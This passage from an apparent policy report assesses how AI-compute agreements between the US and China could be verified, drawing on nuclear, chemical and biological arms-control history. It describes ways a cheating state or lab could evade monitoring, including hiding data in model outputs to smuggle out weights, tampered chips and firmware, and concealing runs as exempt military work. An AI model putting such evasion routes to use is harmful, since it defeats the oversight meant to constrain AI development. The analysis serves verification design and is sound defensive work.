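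To protect the secrets, the parties had to accept a weaker form of verification. They had considered proving that each object was a real warhead or warhead component, but decided that this would raise far greater security concerns. The agreed test could show only that a container held enough weapons-grade plutonium, so in principle Russia could have passed it with plutonium that had never been part of a weapon.

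The working group also had to decide how much cheating would matter. It assumed that a state secretly taking back about 1 per cent of the monitored material might be preparing a strategic change. About 300 random checks would detect a loss of that size 95 per cent of the time, according to the sampling formula used earlier for data-centre records.

By September 2001, according to the IAEA (2001), engineers had demonstrated a prototype in the United States, and the parties had named possible sites in both countries. Two months later, Shea writes, Russia and the United States were close to agreeing on a model contract with the agency. The governments of George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin, which took office after the initiative began, were less interested in it. In 2002 the parties declared the work a success and left each state to negotiate its own agreement with the IAEA, but no such negotiations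 took place.

The working group's final report was slightly generous in finding "no technical problem" that would stop the IAEA from doing the job. At a seminar reported in VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* (2014), Shea said the parties had not solved the problem of authenticating the equipment. The inspector may suspect that a device built by Russia always shows "pass", and Russia may suspect that one built by the inspector stores the secret readings. A trusted cluster for checking AI records would face the same difficulty.

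Even so, the difficulty of authentication was not what ended the engineers' work. Shea later described the incoming administrations as deciding "to end the effort, call it a success, and walk away". Shea had an interest in defending the project's technical record, but the sequence of events supports this account. A separate plutonium agreement in 2000 had already drawn away political attention. The initiative also did not commit anyone to submit a particular quantity of material, so a government that lost interest could leave without breaking a promise. This is the closest historical case to the thought experiment about confidentiality, because the two governments had most of a working tool and no longer wanted to use it.

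### Comparing warheads without measuring them

An information barrier has to measure the secret before hiding it, so a flaw in its electronics could reveal the secret. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposed a test that never records the secret. It compares an object with a genuine warhead and shows only whether the two match.

In the test, the inspected state, called the host, wants to prove that a closed box contains the same kind of warhead as a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine. A source fires neutrons through the box at a row of detectors containing tiny droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons strike them. Dense parts of the warhead block more neutrons, so fewer bubbles form behind them.

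Before the inspection, the host secretly adds bubbles to each detector to make up for the neutrons that the warhead will block. Suppose an empty beam would produce 1,200 bubbles, and one detector sits behind an inch of steel, which stops 44 per cent of the neutrons. The steel lets through enough for 672 bubbles, so the host puts in 528 beforehand:

528 + 672 = 1,200

The host does the same for every detector, with a different number each time. If the object matches, every detector ends up at about 1,200 bubbles, give or take about 35 from random variation. The inspector could have predicted that result, and so learns nothing about the design. If the steel were missing, the same detector would show 528 + 1,200 = 1,728 bubbles.

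A dishonest host could try to prepare detectors that fit a fake warhead. To prevent this, the inspector randomly assigns the sets of detectors to the objects after the host has prepared one set for each. With one genuine warhead and one fake, the host has a 50 per cent chance that each set goes to the object it was made for. Over five rounds with fresh detectors, the chance of this happening every time is about 3 per cent.

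*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) describes tests of a simple version with seven detectors, using blocks of steel and aluminium in place of a warhead. When the blocks matched the reference arrangement, the bubble counts varied randomly around the expected total. The researchers also tried four fakes. They easily detected the three made by swapping the blocks from left to right, adding a steel cube or removing one. The fourth, with an aluminium cube in place of a steel one, was harder to detect. Random variation alone would produce a result that unusual about once in 77 tests, so an inspector would probably want to repeat the measurement.

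A cheating host might also replace nearly all its warheads with fakes. Philippe and colleagues calculated that if nine of ten objects were fakes, and a mismatched fake passed the test one time in ten, the host would escape detection 19 per cent of the time. They think the 81 per cent chance of being caught may be enough to deter cheating, and further rounds of testing would raise it.

Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, describe more serious difficulties in *Zero Knowledge Protocol*. They point out that the test proves only that the objects are the same, so they could all be empty containers. At least one object must therefore be a warhead that the inspector already believes is genuine, perhaps because it came straight off a deployed missile. Both sides must also guard that warhead between inspections so that nobody can swap it.

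Mistakes can also reveal secrets. If the neutron source failed to switch on, the detectors would show only the bubbles that the host had added, which form a negative image of the warhead. A slight misalignment repeated over many inspections could gradually reveal the edges of its parts. Philippe and colleagues regard leakage as a useful penalty for a host that cheats, but an accident could also expose an honest host's secrets.

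No treaty has used the method. Researchers have since tried other particle beams. *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* (2023) still describes the ideal protocol as unfinished. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) presents a software prototype for a related task, tracking warheads without disclosing sensitive operational data. The prototype combines cryptographic standards so that two rival states don't have to rely on the same one.

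Earlier treaties mostly limited missiles and bombers, so they didn't need a test of whether an object was a real warhead. A treaty limiting warheads would need one, but New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, ended without a successor. The warhead test is therefore weak evidence for or against the claim that privacy-preserving technology is the binding constraint. In twelve years, this promising test did not lead governments to negotiate a warhead treaty. But the test is incomplete, and no government has yet had to decide whether it would sign such a treaty only if the treaty included the test.

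### Managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 protects secrets mainly through procedure. Its short-notice visits, called challenge inspections, can cover sites a state has never declared. American officials had privately opposed such visits in 1984 for fear of exposing unrelated secrets. The convention addresses that fear through managed access, rules that let the inspected state limit what inspectors see.

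The treaty text, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, sets out a timetable. The inspected state learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors reach the country. It may propose a wider site boundary than the one requested, and the two sides can negotiate over it for up to three days. Every vehicle that leaves during this time must be recorded. The inspectors must get inside the site within 108 hours of arriving in the country.

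Inside, the inspected state may remove papers from offices, cover equipment and log off computers. It may ask inspectors to choose a sample of the buildings instead of visiting them all, or admit only one inspector to an especially sensitive room. It may also restrict chemical analysis to checking whether a sample contains substances on the treaty's lists, a rule that in effect serves as an information barrier. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show that anything it has hidden is unrelated to the suspected violation. The inspectors may not keep irrelevant material, and none of them may come from the country that requested the inspection.

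Of the six cases, the Chemical Weapons Convention is the best candidate for a treaty unlocked by protecting secrets. Officials in 1984 objected to a specific kind of exposure, negotiators wrote rules to prevent it, and the United States signed. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, counted 193 member states in December 2025, and inspectors had verified the destruction of all declared stockpiles by 2023. But the Cold War also ended between 1984 and 1993. The same governments became less afraid of each other while negotiators were improving the text, so we can't separate the two causes using the available cases.

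No state had requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, 28 years after the treaty came into force, according to *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) by the OPCW, the convention's inspection body. Managed access had therefore not been tried in the situation it was meant for. Suspicions did arise, and the OPCW sent special missions to Syria and several other countries, but under different arrangements. In May 2026, after searching with the support of the Syrian authorities, its inspectors reported dozens of undeclared chemical munitions in Syria, according to AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Managed access may have made the right to inspect acceptable to governments partly because they expected to use it rarely.

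The procedure would be less useful in a data centre. Chemical inspectors can often ignore the computers because the evidence is in the pipes, tanks and soil, but AI inspectors need evidence that is inside the computers, mixed up with the secrets. Logging the computers off would protect the secrets but also keep inspectors from the evidence. Four and a half days would also be plenty of time to delete files, unless a network tap had already fingerprinted the traffic. Managed access could still hide other things in the building, such as a neighbouring military cluster or papers on a desk, but checking the work itself would need a different tool.

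### The biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but has no system for checking compliance. Members began negotiating one in 1995. By July 2001 the chairman had produced a draft protocol, and more than 50 of the roughly 55 countries in the talks had supported it as a basis for agreement, according to Pearson, Dando and Sims in *Compounding the Error in Rejecting the Composite Protocol*. On 25 July the United States rejected the draft, and the negotiations collapsed.

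The United States objected in Geneva that the draft protocol would not make it easier to verify compliance and would put national security and confidential business information at risk (Mahley 2001, *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*). According to a report of the same day, it wanted to protect its defensive research against biological weapons and its companies' trade secrets (Kellerhals 2001, *Proposed Biological Weapons Protocol Unfixable, U.S. Official Says*). Separately, the same report said, it wanted to preserve the international arrangements that restrict exports of sensitive technology.

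Perfect confidentiality tools would have dealt with the risk to companies and to defensive research. They might also have answered the complaint about weak verification. As Daley notes, a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, so inspectors have to look closely. Negotiators could have agreed to closer inspections if these had not exposed how a factory makes its vaccines. Up to this point, the case fits Coe and Vaynman's theory well.

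The dispute over export controls would have remained, as would the difficulty of finding a small undeclared laboratory. It is also unclear how much the stated reasons mattered. *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (2001) called the American assessment illogical. James Leonard, a former US ambassador who had testified to Congress on the same panel as Mahley two weeks before the rejection, thought that even an imperfect protocol would make the United States safer. Officials in one government could thus reach opposite conclusions about the same draft and the same risks, which suggests that the decision depended on how much they valued the agreement as well as on what inspectors might see.

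The convention still has no verification system. According to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), a working group on strengthening it ended its ninth session on 21 August 2026 with a brief procedural report. The group has one more session scheduled, from 7 to 11 December, and is due to report to a review conference in 2027. In September 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would lead an effort to build an AI system for verifying compliance with the convention. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* argues that such a system could help members collect and interpret information but could not create a verification regime that they have not agreed to.

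### Reading a record of six cases

The last column of this table gives a judgement on whether inspections that leaked nothing would have produced an agreement, with everything else unchanged. Historians could reasonably dispute several of these judgements.

| Case | How the parties handled secrecy | Outcome | Would leak-proof inspections have been enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-ban talks, 1958–63 | Dropped the tests that needed inspectors | Limited treaty | Doubtful, because the US military wanted to keep testing |
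| Comprehensive test ban | Monitored mostly from a distance | Signed, not in force | Probably not |
| Trilateral Initiative | Information barriers | No agreement to use them | No, because both governments had lost interest |
| Warhead comparison | Zero-knowledge test | Experiments only | Unknown, because no negotiation has depended on it |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Managed access | Treaty in force; no challenge inspections | Perhaps, though the end of the Cold War also helped |
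| Biological weapons protocol | Disputed draft | Rejected | Possibly, if export controls were a minor objection |

Six cases are too few to separate the causes. If an agreement depends on three yes-or-no conditions, such as safe inspections, political interest and military consent, there are eight possible combinations, more than there are cases. The cases also aren't independent, because the United States took part in all the negotiations and the Soviet Union or Russia was the main counterpart in several. Most of the evidence about motives comes from American documents and from participants defending their own decisions.

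A larger sample is of limited help. Wan, Miars and colleagues scored the verification provisions of 31 arms-control agreements from 0 to 100 in *Trust but Quantify*. Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but with many exceptions. The Biological Weapons Convention scored 19 and START I, a US-Soviet treaty on strategic nuclear weapons, scored 59. Wan and colleagues think political conditions explain the exceptions better than danger does. That is plausible, but they didn't score political conditions, and they chose the scoring weights themselves during a two-day research event.

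The 31 cases also include only agreements that were reached, so they leave out any that secrecy prevented. A government that expects inspections to expose too much may never propose a treaty, or may drop the idea after a private meeting that leaves no public record. If this happens often, secrecy has prevented far more agreements than the known cases suggest. This is plausible, given that American officials privately objected to their own government's proposals during the Cold War. But a government that doesn't want limits on its weapons won't propose a treaty either, so the lack of a public record doesn't show which reason applied.

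## Can cryptography stand in for trust between rivals?

An inspection that exposed no secrets would still be of little use to a government that did not believe the result, so mistrust is a separate obstacle from secrecy. Chinese officials might be satisfied that a device reveals nothing about Chinese models, while American officials suspect that someone in China has tampered with it.

There is plenty of mistrust between the United States and China. Kimmel, a former US diplomat, writes in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that past efforts at dialogue turned into airings of grievances or broke down over unrelated issues. Chinese state media have accused the United States of confusing AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. In *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) quote Vice President JD Vance as saying he didn't know whether the United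 States would pause AI development if the risks became intolerable. One reason he gave was that China might not pause too.

### An agreement designed for mistrust

Wagman (2026), a former chair of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that a workable agreement should assume no trust. On this argument, restraint makes sense for each government only if it is confident that the other is also constrained. The US and China are unlikely to agree about surveillance, censorship or military uses of AI, but neither gains from losing control of systems that can copy themselves or build their own successors. They could therefore agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI doing a fast-growing share of AI research, and on which kinds of development would slow or stop when those signs appeared.

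Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible. Cheating only has to be easy enough to detect, and costly enough, that compliance becomes the better choice. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a draft design from MIRI, takes a similar condition from cryptography. A state will not cheat if

chance of being caught × cost of being caught > expected gain from cheating

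Suppose a secret training run would be worth $10 billion to a government, and being caught would cost it $50 billion in lost trade. Any chance of detection above 20 per cent should deter it. If the government expects a weak response that would cost it only $12 billion, the chance has to be above 83 per cent. Engineers can raise the chance of detection, but the cost of being caught depends on how the other government would respond.

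A state that wants to cheat while appearing to comply also has to avoid detection every time. If it runs a 1 per cent risk of exposure on each of 300 days, it has about a 95 per cent chance of being caught at least once. Cankaya sees this as a large advantage for the inspector, because an openly hostile attacker could keep trying.

The advantage shrinks if a cheating state can blame gaps in its records on hardware faults. Cankaya and colleagues estimate, from failure rates Meta published for one training run, that a cluster of 200,000 chips would have about 96 unexpected hardware failures a day. Some of these could leave gaps that look like cheating. The inspecting state couldn't treat every gap as a violation without soon destroying the agreement, but it would deter nobody if it accepted every excuse. Cankaya wants the two sides to test the system together until they know what ordinary faults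 look like, and to agree on a series of steps, each disclosing more, that ends in a finding of either error or malice.

### Who made the chip?

Both governments must trust the equipment used in an agreement of this kind, though neither has to believe the other's promises. If an American-designed chip in a Chinese data centre records how much computing a laboratory does, China has to consider whether the maker built in a secret way to read the data or switch the chip off. The United States has to consider whether somebody altered the chip after delivery.

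Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse describe an American bill, the Chip Security Act, that would require advanced American AI chips to contain a way of verifying their location. The bill is aimed at smuggling, but it gives Chinese buyers reason to wonder whether the chips report more than their location, which would be hard for them to check.

In 2026, Ilhan and colleagues surveyed ways of checking chips and concluded, as Cankaya and colleagues report, that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable attacker. Such an attacker could hide a flaw in a block of circuitry that the designer bought from another firm, change the chemical treatment of a few transistors, or swap the piece of silicon inside the package. No software update can repair such a flaw once the chip is in use.

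Cankaya therefore proposes that each government should distrust any chip it did not make and assemble at home, even after inspecting it. Governments should also distrust software they did not write, unless they can check it by mathematical proof. Taken literally, this rule would stop even the US government from trusting many of the best American-designed chips, because TSMC makes them in Taiwan.

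Open designs are one proposed remedy. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse support the flexHEG, a secure processor that monitors what goes into and out of an AI chip and can block forbidden work. They want its design to be fully public so that every party can check it. But publishing a design doesn't prove that the factory followed it, and Baker and colleagues list verifying this as an unsolved problem.

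The most thorough scans take a chip apart layer by layer, so inspectors could examine only a sample. Suppose the two governments order 1,000 identical monitoring devices and choose 60 at random to take apart. If a saboteur has altered 50 devices, the sample will include at least one of them more than 95 per cent of the time. If the saboteur has altered only one, the inspectors will miss it 94 per cent of the time. Randomly assigning the remaining devices to locations would help, because the saboteur could no longer choose which cable the altered one monitors. All of this assumes the inspectors would recognise the alteration when they saw it.

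A chip that passes inspection can still change if somebody updates its firmware, the basic software that controls it. Under the flexHEG proposal, an agreed number of parties would have to approve each update, so the maker could not act alone. If there are two parties and both must approve, either can block an update, including one that repairs a security flaw or lowers an outdated threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers a more ambitious idea, in which several parties must cryptographically approve a training run before it can start. It finds no prototype and no settled answer on which parties would sign or what happens if one of them doesn't reply.

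The flexHEG could enforce a treaty as well as verify compliance, which is probably a disadvantage for rivals. A device that can stop forbidden runs can also stop permitted ones, perhaps during a crisis. Baker and colleagues advise caution with such devices and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. A device that only keeps records would be easier for either government to accept.

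### Doing without a shared chip

Cankaya's design is meant to avoid the problem by having no digital component that both sides must trust. Several small processors from different supply chains would fingerprint the same traffic and compare their results, and each government would rely on the processors it had made. These processors do so little that both countries could make their own without the most advanced factories. The only shared parts would be simple analogue ones, such as the optical splitter, which inspectors can examine directly.

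A small part of the design shows how cryptography can replace trust. Internet traffic contains some fields that need unpredictable numbers, and anybody who chose those numbers could use them to smuggle out a message. In Cankaya and colleagues' network device, the two sides choose them together:

1. Each side's machine picks a string of random bits and sends the other a commitment to it, which fixes the choice without revealing it.
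2. Both machines reveal their strings, and each checks the other's against the commitment.
3. The device combines the strings, writing 0 where the bits match and 1 where they differ. For example, 1011 and 0110 give 1101.

As long as one side chose at random, the other cannot steer the result. Neither has to believe anything about its rival's machine.

The same device also shows how much remains to be solved after this kind of problem. A dishonest laboratory could hide data in its models' answers to customers by choosing between words that the inspector's re-run would accept equally well. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this channel could carry about 0.1 bits per token. At that rate, 200,000 chips producing 2,000 tokens a second each could leak 40 million bits a second, enough to smuggle out a secretly trained one-terabyte model in under three days. This is a worst case, in which the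 laboratory controls every answer and the chips are always busy. Re-runs that match the original answers to the last bit would prevent most of this leakage.

Somebody must also install and monitor the equipment. Cankaya assumes that cameras or guards would record who enters the data centre and which devices they touch. The inspecting state would install sensors to detect hidden radio or sound signals, and these sensors could send out only an alarm. The inspected state might worry that its rival had recruited the inspectors, so it could insist on teams of people from different backgrounds who watch one another. The design needs much less trust in chips but a good deal of physical security. It is still a draft, and Cankaya asks security experts to find its mistakes.

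### Who reads the result?

Some Chinese scholars are also hopeful about cryptographic proof. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, Dong argues that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. Tamper-evident records could show which model ran, what tools it used and what it did, and the developer would not be the only one to hold them.

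Such records are well suited to questions of fact. Whether a training method counts as safety research, or a test result as alarming, is a matter of judgement, and Chiesa and colleagues' result about secret molecules applies to such questions. In their proof, a company makes up a molecule and follows the honest procedure with faked laboratory results. Its messages look exactly like those of a company with a real product. The buyer can tell the two apart only by asking the real laboratory about that molecule, which requires knowing what it is. The same limit applies to debate, a method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge.

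Signed answers remove the limit, but everyone then depends on the signer to answer honestly and guard the signing key. In an AI agreement, the signer might be an expert panel or the AI inspector described earlier. Cryptography could prove that the panel had approved a training run, but the two governments would still have to agree on who sits on the panel.

Adversaries have often used an institution to stand in for trust. In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues found that institutions played a disproportionate role in past arms control inspections between adversaries, which they take as a sign that an institution's credibility matters. The finding comes from a short research event, and the pattern could also arise because the only adversaries with any chance of reaching an agreement are those that can agree on an institution. For the near term, Chennery and colleagues recommend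 oversight between governments and laboratories while states prepare the ground for a multilateral body.

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty gives its technical body much less power. The body must pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China, and each government checks compliance itself with help from its own intelligence agencies. Neither would have to trust the body's verdict, but each would let its rival see all the information the body held. The treaty therefore deals with mistrust by increasing the exposure that confidentiality tools are meant to reduce.

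### Building the tools together

A government may have more confidence in a tool if its own engineers helped design it and tried to break it. Shih and colleagues, whose paper has both Chinese and Western authors, discuss how the two countries could advance "mutually trusted R&D" on verification. They describe three complementary approaches to checking a claim, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. They caution that the methods are at different stages of maturity, and that finding arrangements both countries accept will take more research, testing and discussions with public authorities and companies. They present verification as a way to widen cooperation on cross-border risks, and their paper as preparation for more capable AI that may need more ambitious measures.

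Scholars from both countries agreed on this much, which is encouraging, but they do not speak for their governments. Working together also leaves some reasons for suspicion, because an engineer who learns how a device works also learns how to attack it. Cankaya notes that a state could build a copy of the whole system, practise on it in secret, and use only the attacks that worked. The state would still have to defeat every layer of defence at once without being noticed.

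Daley suggests rules for joint testing that might keep the suspicion manageable. The parties would agree in advance on what kind of attacker to test against, disclose who paid for the tests, and have independent teams repeat them. They could publish some of the work. If details might help someone cheat, a panel trusted by all parties would see the methods and release only the conclusions, with a range of uncertainty. If official cooperation is impossible at first, each country could begin with its own tests, or scientists could start unofficially.

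Joint tests would also be useful politically. Opponents of an agreement can always describe a new way to cheat, but they will find it harder to present it as proof that verification is hopeless if engineers from both countries have already tried it and measured how often it works. Both governments would still have to trust the panel, and Daley does not claim otherwise.

### What harmless figures can reveal

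Even if both governments trust the equipment, each may suspect that the other wants the data for something else. Harmless-looking records can reveal other secrets once a rival combines them, a danger Daley calls collateral inference.

Even summary figures can reveal what a laboratory or country wants to keep secret. Suppose a laboratory reports only the share of its chips in use each week. Twice the share rises to 95 per cent for a month and then falls, and each time a new model comes out ten weeks later. When it rises a third time, a rival can predict the release date. Adding up figures from many sites does not necessarily help. If a country reports only its total computing, and the total falls by 8 per cent in a week when satellite images show that one site's cooling has stopped, the rival learns how large that site is.

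Yes-or-no answers can also leak information. An inspector who can ask whether a run was below any chosen threshold can halve the range of possible values with each question by asking about its midpoint. Twenty answers narrow the true figure to about one millionth of the original range, which is enough to reveal almost any single number.

Negotiators can fix the questions in advance and limit how often inspectors ask them. They can also make the reports less frequent or less exact, though either change would weaken detection. Quarterly reports would hide the timing of a laboratory's experiments, but the 29-day run in the earlier example could end two months before anyone read about it.

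Daley's filterability rule says that the inspected state can verify what inspectors collect, keep and pass on. To meet it, technical staff would have to specify what each monitoring method can reveal beyond the claim it checks. They would then test how much information leaks when inspectors repeat their questions and combine the answers with other data.

Existing designs meet parts of this requirement. The surest way to control what an inspector collects is never to measure the secret. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) proposes equipment that counts only neutrons that arrive within set time windows. A neutron's arrival time depends on its energy, so the inspector gets counts at a few chosen energies but not the full spectrum, which could reveal more about the warhead's design.

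The information inspectors pass on is also fairly easy to control while it travels along a known cable, as the optical splitter in Cankaya and colleagues' device shows. But if the device sends one fingerprint for each batch of data, anyone counting the fingerprints can tell how busy the data centre is. Sending them at a constant rate, with dummies when traffic is light, would hide this.

Controlling what the inspectors keep is much harder. Wiping a machine's memory can show that the machine no longer holds a file, but not that nobody copied the file beforehand. Once a figure has reached a foreign government, no known technique can prove that every copy is gone. The only safe assumption is that the government will keep it, so a confidentiality tool has to protect the data before it leaves.

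Daley points to recent work on minimal disclosure that measured leakage in six bounded verification tasks and found a way to reduce it. This shows that engineers can measure leakage instead of arguing about it in general terms. But a treaty would involve many such tasks over several years, and the other side's intelligence agencies would combine the results with everything else they knew. Daley expects some leakage whatever the design.

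### Doubts that better evidence cannot settle

Technical work can help most where governments mistrust the evidence. It can make altering a record, hiding a message in a cable or secretly controlling a device much harder, and joint tests can show each government how well the defences hold. Wagman is right that none of this requires either government to think well of the other. But an agreement also depends on what the governments expect each other to do next, and instruments can provide little evidence about that.

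A government can keep every rule this year and leave the agreement the next. Nuclear inspectors deal with this by estimating how long a state would need to produce enough uranium for a bomb, and visiting often enough to notice in time. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse point out that there is no mature science for making the same estimate about AI, because new abilities can appear unexpectedly. Better forecasting would help, perhaps more than better cryptography, though governments could use it only to estimate how much warning they would get.

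Both governments also have to believe that cheating would bring consequences. Daley suggests graduated ones, such as stricter inspections or suspending access to each other's markets. A network tap might prove that a forbidden run took place, but a president might still refuse to impose sanctions that would hurt American companies. If Beijing expects Washington to overlook a violation for the sake of trade, even a reliable tap will do little to deter it.

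Finally, a government may distrust the purpose of the agreement. If Chinese leaders think American safety proposals are meant to keep China behind, proof that American laboratories obey the rules will not reassure them. A freeze favours whoever was ahead when it began, even if both sides observe it perfectly. To change their minds, the United States would have to offer different terms.

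## Do military exemptions put the most important computing out of reach?

Two governments could agree on terms and equipment they both trusted and still exempt their armed forces and intelligence agencies. If one side's exempt data centres are large enough to train a forbidden model, careful checks on its companies will not reassure the other side.

### How existing texts draw the line

The European Union's main law on AI, the AI Act, contains one such exemption. Article 2, as reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 2 Scope*, excludes AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption applies to anyone doing such work, including a ministry's private contractors. If a company sells one system to both a hospital and an army, the Act covers only the hospital's use.

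The same article also excludes research and development before a model or system reaches the market. An army that trained a model for its own use would therefore be outside the Act under both this exclusion and the military one. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which simplified the Act in July 2026, changed other paragraphs of Article 2 but not the military exclusion.

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, excludes national defence entirely from its *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Governments also need not apply the convention to national security, on the understanding that they still respect international law and their own democratic institutions. A government could choose to apply the rules to its intelligence agencies, but the other members could not require it to. *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework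 Convention on AI* (2024), published on the legal blog Opinio Juris, calls this a blanket exemption and notes that the official explanatory report extends it to every type of organisation.

The official reasons for these exclusions are legal and have little to do with secrecy. The AI Act's preamble, reproduced in DATUREX's *Recital 24*, cites the international law that already governs defence and the EU's founding treaty, which leaves national security to the member states. The European Commission (2025) traces the convention's defence exclusion to the Council of Europe's own statute. Better confidentiality tools would not have changed those legal limits. However, the statute doesn't explain the convention's separate clause on national security, and governments may have had other unstated reasons.

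These texts are only a rough guide to what Washington and Beijing might agree to. They regulate products and protect people's rights, and neither provides for inspections by a rival state. Arms-control treaties exist to limit armed forces, so they can hardly exempt them. An agreement on large training runs would fall somewhere between these two kinds of agreement, because it would regulate a commercial industry partly out of fear of its military uses.

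### Why a cluster is harder than a missile

Negotiators who wanted to exempt military work would first have to define it, which even lawyers find difficult. Verfassungsblog, a site for legal scholars, says it is hard to separate national security, which the AI Act exempts, from public security, which it does not. Software that searches a crowd for terrorists could plausibly count as either.

Outsiders could often tell from a missile's hardware whether its use was military or civilian. Vaynman and Volpe look for four signs that separate the two uses of a technology: what it looks like, how its makers develop it, where its owners put it, and how fast they could convert it from one use to the other. By the 1970s, most of these signs clearly distinguished long-range missiles in silos from civilian technology.

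An AI cluster does badly on all four. The army's chips can be the same model as the company's, in the same building, running much the same training software. Converting the cluster means loading a different program, which takes minutes. In the morning, a cluster of 100,000 chips might use 70,000 to train a commercial model, 20,000 to sort intercepted messages for an intelligence agency and 10,000 to run simulations for an army, and the shares could be quite different by evening.

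If the agreement exempts work by its purpose, inspectors cannot check whether the operator is using the exemption honestly, because the exemption bars them from examining the jobs the operator claims are exempt. The 30,000 chips doing exempt work that morning could complete the 10²⁶-operation run from the earlier examples in a little over three months, and inspectors would have only the government's word that the chips were sorting messages.

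### What exemptions do to the tools

A confidentiality tool can only check the data centres where it is installed. Suppose both governments put the leak-proof device in every commercial data centre but keep it out of every military one. A government that wanted to train a forbidden model would do it in a military data centre, and its rival would know that. The device would prove that companies were complying, but it wouldn't address the main worry, which is forbidden training by governments. Strict rules for companies might even make things worse by giving a government a reason to move chips and researchers to exempt military sites. If defence ministries insist on a broad exemption, better cryptography won't produce an agreement.

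How much a military exemption matters depends on who owns the chips. Harack and colleagues observe that civilian institutions have driven the frontier of AI so far. If the agreement exempts only clusters owned by the armed forces, it still covers most of the computing that could train a frontier model. A government could take over a company's cluster, but if 100,000 declared chips suddenly stopped reporting, that would give its rival the warning the agreement was meant to provide. An exemption based on purpose is a much more serious problem, because a company working for the government could claim it without moving any chips.

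### Could better tools shrink the exemption?

Harack and colleagues are aiming for a system in which an army could show a rival that it was following the rules without revealing anything else, not even where its chips were.

One of their ideas is a data centre in shipping containers. Inspectors from both sides would check the hardware and its monitoring equipment, and the army would then move the containers to a secret location. The equipment would keep recording what the chips did. At about 100 chips per 12-metre container, the figure used in the earlier table of hidden sites, 10,000 chips would fill 100 containers.

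Harack and colleagues list this as a subject for research, and it looks hard. The monitoring equipment would spend years out of the inspectors' sight, held by people who could open it and might want to. It would also have to report without revealing its location through, for instance, the timing or route of its messages.

Their simpler suggestion is to keep AI data centres away from other sensitive equipment. An inspector visiting a cluster on an air base will see the aircraft, whereas there is less to hide in an industrial park. Each government can do this alone and without cryptography, though it is much cheaper to do before the data centre is built. It would not make the military work on the cluster any less secret.

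The Chemical Weapons Convention provides some precedent for including military sites, since its challenge inspections can cover them. But no state has yet requested one, so we know that states will agree to such inspections in a treaty, but not whether they would accept one in practice.

The main reason to doubt that the exemption could be smaller is that armed forces may object to the limits themselves. Harack and colleagues acknowledge that militaries and intelligence agencies may see any restriction on their behaviour as a handicap to the state. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff took roughly this view of a nuclear test ban in 1963. Better privacy tools could win over a defence ministry that was afraid of being watched, but would be unlikely to persuade one that wanted to train the largest model it could.

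### Capping exempt computing

Negotiators could instead let the armed forces keep inspectors out but limit how many chips they have. The army could then do what it liked in its own data centres, without enough computing to break the main rule there. The number of chips that a training run needs is

chips = operations in the run ÷ (useful operations per second per chip × seconds available)

A run of 10²⁷ operations over 90 days, for example, would need about 320,000 chips. This assumes each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly an H100 at 40 per cent of its peak speed, or about 3.1 × 10²¹ over the 90 days. An army with 10,000 exempt chips could do about 3 per cent of the run in that time, and would need almost eight years to finish it.

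The figures change a lot with a newer chip. Nvidia's B200, from the generation after the H100, has a peak speed of about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit number format common in training, and about twice that in a less precise 8-bit format. The table assumes every chip runs at 40 per cent of its peak, which may be too high for 8-bit training.

| Chip and number format | Useful operations per second | Chips needed for 10²⁷ in 90 days | Share that 10,000 chips complete in 90 days | Time for 10,000 chips to finish |
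|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 4 × 10¹⁴ | 320,000 | 3% | 8 years |
| B200, 16-bit | 9 × 10¹⁴ | 143,000 | 7% | 3½ years |
| B200, 8-bit | 1.8 × 10¹⁵ | 71,000 | 14% | 21 months |

An army could thus more than quadruple its exempt computing without exceeding a limit of 10,000 chips. Negotiators would do better to cap total operations per second, in a stated number format, so that the army had to hand back old chips when it bought faster ones. The cap would also have to apply to the country as a whole, because 32 agencies and contractors with separate allowances of 10,000 H100s would together have enough for the full run.

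The size of a safe exemption depends heavily on the threshold. An exemption for 10,000 H100s looks fairly harmless if the limit is 10²⁷ operations, but under the 10²⁴ limit in MIRI's draft treaty, those chips could complete a forbidden run in three days. Limiting the army to 3 per cent of such a run over 90 days would mean capping the exemption at about ten chips, which no defence ministry would accept.

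Better training methods would also make the cap less effective over time. If training efficiency improves threefold a year, then in a little over three years 10,000 H100s will be able to match in 90 days what takes 10²⁷ operations today. If it improves tenfold a year, they will reach that point in about 18 months. The cap would therefore have to be lowered repeatedly, even though the armed forces would probably be asking for a higher one.

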